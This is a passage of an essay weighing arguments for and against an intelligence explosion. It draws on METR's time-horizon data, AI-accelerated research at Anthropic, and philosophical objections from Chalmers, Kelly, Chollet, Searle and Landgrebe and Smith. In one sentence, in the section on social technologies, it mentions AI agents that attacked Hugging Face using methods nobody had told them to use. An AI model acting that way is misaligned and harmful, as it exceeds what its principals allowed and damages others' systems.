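Thorstad also examines two of the best-known philosophical defences of the intelligence explosion. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to an increase of more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he claimed that a relatively small advantage in ability over the average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, when the average person would design nothing important.

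Thorstad answers that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made, and that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design a computer. Both points are correct, and the example can't support the long series of improvements that Chalmers's conclusion needs.

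In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom models the speed of AI improvement as the effort applied to improving it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. He then imagines that AI had been doubling in ability every 18 months under constant effort, roughly as Moore's law and better software might suggest. Once the AI supplied the effort itself, its ability would grow a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approach infinity at 18.

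In the growth model, Bostrom's assumption amounts to an infinite *r*, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Thorstad correctly objects that Bostrom treats the effort behind Moore's law as constant, when it rose 18-fold. But correcting this changes the forecast little. With *r* at 5, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last, instead of 0.5. Thorstad's reply therefore depends mostly on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

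Thorstad's remaining criticism of Bostrom is stronger. Bostrom suggests that AI might improve quickly by reading a whole library, by running on better machines, or through one clever insight in software. Thorstad finds the first two gains plausible but too small to produce superintelligence. Humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, he argues, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far." He says the third suggestion merely restates the hope that AI will improve quickly.

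### How fast AI's abilities are growing

Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a measure that at least appears to fit this description. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. The measure, called a model's time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

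The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. These results are evidence against the expectation that progress would flatten out soon after Thorstad wrote.

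In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made part of the early growth in time horizons look faster than it was.

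*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested another weakness in METR's analysis, which treats the human time for each task as exactly known even when only a few people tried the task or none succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves, meaning the lengths of task AI can do, were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

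The tasks also leave out a lot of real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about the work AI does internally. At an 80% success rate, extending METR's trend predicts tasks 33 times as long as those AI handles at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

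One likely reason is that companies can train AI by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

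This matters for self-improvement because research includes both sorts of work. AI can write and run an experiment, then check whether a score went up. Choosing which experiment is worth running takes judgement, and the result may not be clear for months. If AI stays weak at this, human judgement will be the bottleneck that Thorstad's argument predicts. But the test of evaluation design is a single task, and AI has recently become good at many things it did badly a year earlier.

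### AI research inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal records of test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR staff guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

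The estimate depends heavily on how the scores are analysed and which models are included. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the main reasons for the conclusion.

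Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Thorstad's bottlenecks haven't appeared yet either. METR's staff found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also removed their analysis of this.

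Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better software and from training on more chips, and the second has not sped up. For overall progress to double, software must improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so if labour and chips matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she puts the figure today at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

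Tadepalli thinks this overstates AI's contribution to the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but he argues that this doesn't rule out growth in the chips Anthropic uses for research. When he includes those chips, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, governments could slow the process by limiting the chips used for research.

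Faster AI progress doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Epoch AI found that progress on its index of AI ability had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing little research then, so a near-doubling of the pace can come from a new method. Even if AI caused the latest speed-up, a large one-off addition of labour would speed up research for a while whether *r* was above or below 1.

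The pace of progress over the next few years would distinguish the two cases. Cotra points out that ideas keep getting harder to find, so Anthropic's AI has to become more and more helpful just to sustain the doubled rate. If progress slows towards its old speed, *r* is probably low or chips are limiting research. If it speeds up again without a matching increase in chips, the self-improvement claim will look much stronger. Cotra says that extending the present trend leads to superintelligence within a year, but she calls that extrapolation naive.

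Better public data would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes measuring how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Some of the companies' scientists take the prospect of runaway improvement seriously enough to discuss limits. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of ability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He would measure ability mainly by how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure leaves out everything a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning.

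### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay whose main objection concerns what happens after the research. They argue that AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it, which usually takes decades. A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

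Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work that had been arranged around a central steam engine. Hospitals, banks and courts have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there hurt people and regulators demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. By one estimate from 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

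American economic data fit this account. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3%. Much of the money goes to imported equipment. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

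These numbers are small for a technology whose makers say that the singularity has arrived. They are strong evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about what AI can do, because national output usually rises some time after a powerful new technology starts working. Output would also have barely moved in the years when electric motors worked well but few factories had reorganised to use them.

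The comparison with electricity may also make adoption look slower than it will be. A company can adopt a better AI model without putting up a new building, and people already have the computers and phones they need. But a law firm that uses AI still needs somebody to check the work, answer for mistakes and win clients' trust. Kapoor was not surprised that AI did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, and much professional work is open-ended.

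Slow adoption is a weak objection to the self-improvement claim because the feedback loop needs very few adopters. Anthropic's researchers know how to use AI, have strong reasons to use it, and can start working with a new model before the public has heard of it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some research requires real-world testing, as when engineers had to drive self-driving cars for millions of miles to find out where their software failed. Cars and medicines do need such testing, but much AI research takes place entirely on computers. The delays they describe could give a hospital years to adjust to each advance without slowing the laboratory working on the next one.

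## Philosophical objections to superintelligence

Most technical critics accept that a machine could be far more intelligent than people, and doubt only that one will arrive quickly. Some philosophers and technologists go further and argue that such a machine is impossible, or that "far more intelligent than people" doesn't describe anything a machine could be. If they are right, AI research will never produce superintelligence, however fast it advances. Their objections are easier to understand alongside the most careful argument for superintelligence, which David Chalmers published in 2010.

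### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of machine intelligence by comparing them with people. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
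2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to create more of these systems.

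He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the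 system for longer. Companies have since improved their language models in both ways.

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. If each generation of machines could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. This assumes that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence, an assumption that would fail if returns to research diminished steeply enough.

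An audience member at a talk where Chalmers gave the argument complained on the IEET website that he refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. The published paper defines them, but only by ranking machines against people and mice. As Chalmers acknowledges, this assumes that intelligence is something people, mice and machines can have more or less of.

### Whether intelligence has a scale

Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who named the Maes–Garreau law, rejected the assumption that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly compares the belief in such a ranking to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, although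 every living species has been evolving for equally long. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that future machines will be "extra-human", or different from people, rather than superhuman.

If he is right, the second and third premises are meaningless rather than false, because the scale on which machines are supposed to pass people doesn't exist.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a more careful version of the objection. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a single score depends on how much each one counts. Different but equally reasonable weights could produce a different ranking.

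Some philosophers call AI a "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some tasks, poor at others, and makes mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, might take a strawberry for a toy poodle. This objection counts against some sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Intelligent people also fall for optical illusions, so such errors don't prove that a system isn't intelligent, though critics often treat them as proof. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do the other things that people with high scores can usually do.

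Mathematicians can construct a single scale of intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages how well a system achieves rewards across all possible environments and gives more weight to those that a short computer program can describe. People score far below the maximum on this measure, which is one answer to Kelly's question of why human intelligence couldn't already be at the limit. But this doesn't show that the weights are right, and someone who wants to know whether a machine would make a good nurse has little reason to adopt them.

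A simpler reply is that some comparisons don't depend on how abilities are weighted. If Anna is better at French and Ben is better at chemistry, their teacher has to decide which subject matters more before she can say who is the better student. But if Anna is better at both, the teacher doesn't have to decide. A superintelligence would beat the best humans at nearly everything, so it would rank above them on almost any reasonable weighting. "Smarter than humans" therefore has a meaning, even if intelligence has no natural scale.

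Kelly also predicts that no single machine will be better than people at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many things, but none of them as well as a tool made for the job. This is an empirical claim about what engineers can build. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect machines to outperform people in many areas while people keep some advantages.

Chalmers had already given a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, perhaps programming, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. It also requires that some ability people care about, such as doing science, improve along with the first. If both conditions hold, machines could become enormously better than people at both abilities, even if nobody ever agreed on what intelligence is.

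Kelly's point about separate abilities still matters to this version. People who are good at one kind of reasoning are often good at others, but the same may not be true of machines. Chalmers admits that an explosion in programming ability might not bring an explosion in wisdom or happiness. He thinks machines that are very good at design might at least be able to create wiser or happier machines if they had that goal.

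*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) describes a September 2026 podcast conversation in which Kelly returned to the subject. He said that people recognise a singularity only in retrospect. Language was one, he said, but nobody at the time announced that it was about to reorganise society. He argued that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off, so the AI singularity will always seem imminent.

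Kelly is right about exponential curves, which double at regular intervals and look the same everywhere once they are rescaled. But in Good's kind of intelligence explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last, and people could notice this by timing the doublings. Kelly calls himself a "protopian", meaning that he expects gradual, uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems. In 2017 he granted that he might be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity was greater than zero.

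### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a related objection to the third premise in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). According to Crivello's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argued that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains, and that people's environment now limits what they can achieve. On this view, a better brain would achieve less than Good supposed.

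Chollet's examples include children who grow up in the wild and never learn to speak, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body, which he doubted would survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist.

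Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that "all possible problems" includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. In such a world, a coin that had come up heads a thousand times would be as likely as ever to come up tails, and no method would work. In the actual world, patterns tend to continue, and some methods find many more of them than others.

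Yudkowsky compares the generality of different methods using coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for one coin, while Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin. But if the flips alternate between heads and tails, Laplace's rule keeps predicting about 50% for each, while a person soon spots the pattern. A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, and some other method could be more general than a person. As Chollet said, an octopus is good at being an octopus, but people have also learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon.

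This refutes the argument from the theorem but not the argument from surroundings, to which Yudkowsky has a different reply. Human Go players depend on centuries of recorded games and on teachers who are better than they are. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play far better than any of them in three days by playing against itself. It could do without human culture because the rules of Go were all it needed to practise.

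Few subjects can be mastered by thinking alone, as Go can. Kelly gives the name "thinkism" to the belief that intelligence alone can solve most problems. He points out that nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking. Biologists have to run experiments and wait for the cells to age. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider, though they would surely find more in the existing data than Kelly allows.

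Because experiments take time, Kelly and Chollet have good reason to say that a superintelligence could not cure every disease in an afternoon. But slow experiments would not prevent such a machine from existing, or from choosing better experiments than people do. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

### Understanding and consciousness

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, he looks up the symbols, and he passes back answers that would satisfy a native speaker. Searle argued that the man understands none of it, and that a computer running a program understands no more than he does. The philosopher Ned Block similarly argued that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent.

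Both arguments are objections to the first premise, specifically to the step from reproducing a brain's behaviour to having AI. Chalmers thinks they are mistaken, but he doesn't need to show this, because for the purposes of his argument he measures intelligence entirely by what a system does. If machines produce results that look superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

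Searle grants the same point in his example, since the answers that come out of the room are as good as anyone's. He also often said that a computer-simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. That is a reasonable warning about pain or love, but it applies poorly to reasoning, because a simulated calculation still gives the right answer.

Searle's objection matters much more to transhumanists. If a computer can't be conscious, then nobody survives as an upload, regardless of how the puzzles about identity are resolved. A galaxy full of brilliant machines with no experiences would also contain nobody to enjoy it, so those who hold the value claim should consider it a poor result.

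In 1972 Hubert Dreyfus argued that the rule-based programs of the time would never match human skill, because that skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules. He was largely right about those programs. But Chalmers notes that Dreyfus left room for brains to work by other mechanical processes, such as those in neural networks, and the argument for superintelligence doesn't require AI to follow explicit rules. Today's neural networks do many things that hand-written rules never could. Dreyfus also thought that understanding depends on having a body and a life among other people, which is harder to test.

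Two more objections concern mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, and so can do something that no machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose agreed, and suggested that brains rely on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

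The weakness in this argument is that a mathematician must know the system is consistent to see that the statement is true, and for a complicated system she may not know. Chalmers answers instead that if brains do use special quantum processes, engineers could one day build machines that use them too.

### What mathematics can model

The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, argue that machines cannot have general intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, so no program can do the same, and that a machine without this ability would not have general intelligence. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025, first published in 2022) extends their argument to human intelligence as a whole.

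The argument depends on a distinction between "logic systems" and "complex systems". Equations can capture a logic system, such as a calculator. A complex system, such as a human being in a society, keeps evolving and responds to its context, so equations describe it only partly and for limited purposes. A computer program is a mathematical model, so it can't reproduce what people do.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) express this in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases at once. They use a gamble from Ole Peters's work to show how this can fail. In each round, a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%, with equal chances. The average of the two multipliers, 1.5 and 0.6, is 1.05, so the average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins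 one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round.

The difference grows quickly. After 100 rounds, a player who began with $100 and won exactly half the time would have about 52 cents, while the expected average across players would be more than $13,000. Nearly all the money would belong to a lucky few, so the average is a very poor guide to what will happen to any one person.

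Machine learning relies on something like such averages. Engineers train a system on past cases, and low error on those cases is evidence of future success only if the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human affairs never follow a fixed distribution, because people keep changing their circumstances and intentions, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee that a system will cope with new cases.

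Critics are right that there is no guarantee an AI will cope with a changing world, but people have no such guarantee either. A person or a machine can cope without a complete model of the world. A doctor who qualified in 1990, for example, has since dealt successfully with diseases and drugs that her teachers never mentioned.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist who taught at the same university as Smith, develops this reply in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says Landgrebe and Smith show at most that current mathematics can't produce a perfect model of the brain. They don't prove that no other mathematics could. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our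 breath," but such a revolution could be unlikely and still be possible.

More importantly, Rapaport argues that AI may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but most people would settle for fewer serious accidents than human drivers have. A machine can also reach the same results as a brain in a different way, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods.

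The dispute over the first premise therefore depends on whether copying the brain is the only way to build human-level intelligence. If it is, Landgrebe and Smith have a strong case. Some of their opponents argue that computers can simulate any physical system and that the brain is one. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reply to proposals to simulate a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers asks only for a copy that behaves roughly like a person. The reply also does not answer his argument from evolution, because evolution produced intelligence without modeling anything.

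The 2019 argument about dialogue is much weaker now that language models hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, allow for "partial emulations" of the mind and compare them to weather forecasts. This comparison supports their opponents' case more than their own, because a forecast leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere and still predicts the weather far better than a person looking at the sky.

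### Large models as social technologies

Landgrebe and Smith think that machines with general intelligence are impossible. Henry Farrell, the political scientist who reviewed Becker's book, and three colleagues think that such machines are possible but that today's AI systems are not among them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know.

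A price is their simplest example. A baker who sees the price of flour rise doesn't need to know whether a drought or a strike caused it, because the price sums up what thousands of other people know. A language model does something similar with human writing, much as Lanier suggests in his comparison with Wikipedia. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

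Farrell and colleagues contrast this with people and other animals, who act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it, and form new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same one day, since brains do. But they think existing systems are very far from it, and that making language models larger would not turn them into agents of this kind. In Chalmers's terms, they doubt that today's form of machine learning is an extendible method that leads to AI+.

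Calling language models a social technology doesn't rule out superhuman performance. A market sets millions of prices better than any official could, and nobody thinks a market has a mind. A language model could be a social technology and still do science better than any scientist.

Two of their other claims do concern performance. The first is that large models work best in common situations and worst in rare or entirely new ones, because they learn from averages. The second is that such models are no more agents than library catalogues are. This second claim is harder to accept now than it was in early 2025, because the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face used methods that nobody had told them to use.

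Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who worked on the earlier paper, defended and extended the view in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They point out that people have long talked about markets and bureaucracies as if they had intentions. They also argue that a computer can find the best way to reach a specified goal, but no calculation shows how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. This argument would apply to a far more capable machine too. Government officials often have to choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, officials running the Work Projects Administration, an American job-creation scheme, had to decide how far to stimulate the economy and how far to give immediate help to the unemployed.

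Greater intelligence would help predict the effects of each choice more accurately, but it would not give the choice itself a correct answer. Many people might come to prefer a superintelligence's decisions, though they would judge them by their own values and might disagree.

### The test of mathematics in 2026

Until recently, people who thought that machines were approaching human abilities relied heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to distrust benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software engineering. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some flaws made the test reject correct solutions, which would understate a model's ability. But several companies' models could also reproduce some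 of the official solutions from memory, which would inflate their scores.

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved it in November 2026, so there was no existing solution to leak. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

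A count published in early December suggests that one famous proof was not a fluke. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

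Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that computers are mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight.

These results refute the idea that a machine must copy the human brain to produce new mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mathematics has explicit rules and so counts as a logic system, which they always said computers could handle. But those rules determine only whether a finished proof is correct, not how to find one. People find proofs using brains that Landgrebe and Smith consider impossible to model, yet Claude found one without modeling any brain.

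The strict form of the argument from Gödel still holds, because it concerns statements that a given system can't prove, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out to have a proof that Lean could check. But people often drew a broader belief from the argument, that difficult mathematics requires a kind of insight no computer can have, and that belief no longer holds.

The results weaken the view of large models as social technologies but do not refute it. Shalizi (2025) described language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Claude learned from generations of mathematicians, and it needed a proof checker and a library that people had built. But nobody can retrieve a proof that doesn't exist yet. If retrieval includes combining old ideas into a new proof, it also includes most of what human mathematicians do. The results also count against the expectation that large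 models do badly at anything entirely new, at least where a computer can check their work. They do not affect Farrell and Shalizi's argument about government, which had set scientific uses of AI aside to concentrate on social ones.

Chollet's claim that surroundings are the bottleneck also looks weaker, at least for mathematics, because human mathematicians had the same literature for many years and didn't find the proof. Kelly can accept the results more easily, because he always expected machines to exceed people in some dimensions. But he also thought that a general-purpose machine could not outperform specialised ones, and the model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis is the same one people use to write software and letters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that excellent mathematics doesn't show that a machine is good at anything else. Chalmers's third premise depends mainly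 on whether the machine is also good at designing AI, which mathematicians can't determine.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves Searle's argument as strong as it was before. He could say that neither Claude nor the proof checker understood a single line of the proof, and that may be true, but the hypothesis is proved whether or not they understood it.

Mathematics tests only some of the abilities the critics had in mind. A computer can check a proof, but it cannot check whether a mediator handled a family quarrel well or whether a government gave the right weight to its poorest citizens. People have fewer ways to tell whether a machine has surpassed them at such tasks. If a machine negotiated a peace treaty that failed after ten years, nobody could rerun the negotiations with a human diplomat to find out whether the diplomat would have done better.
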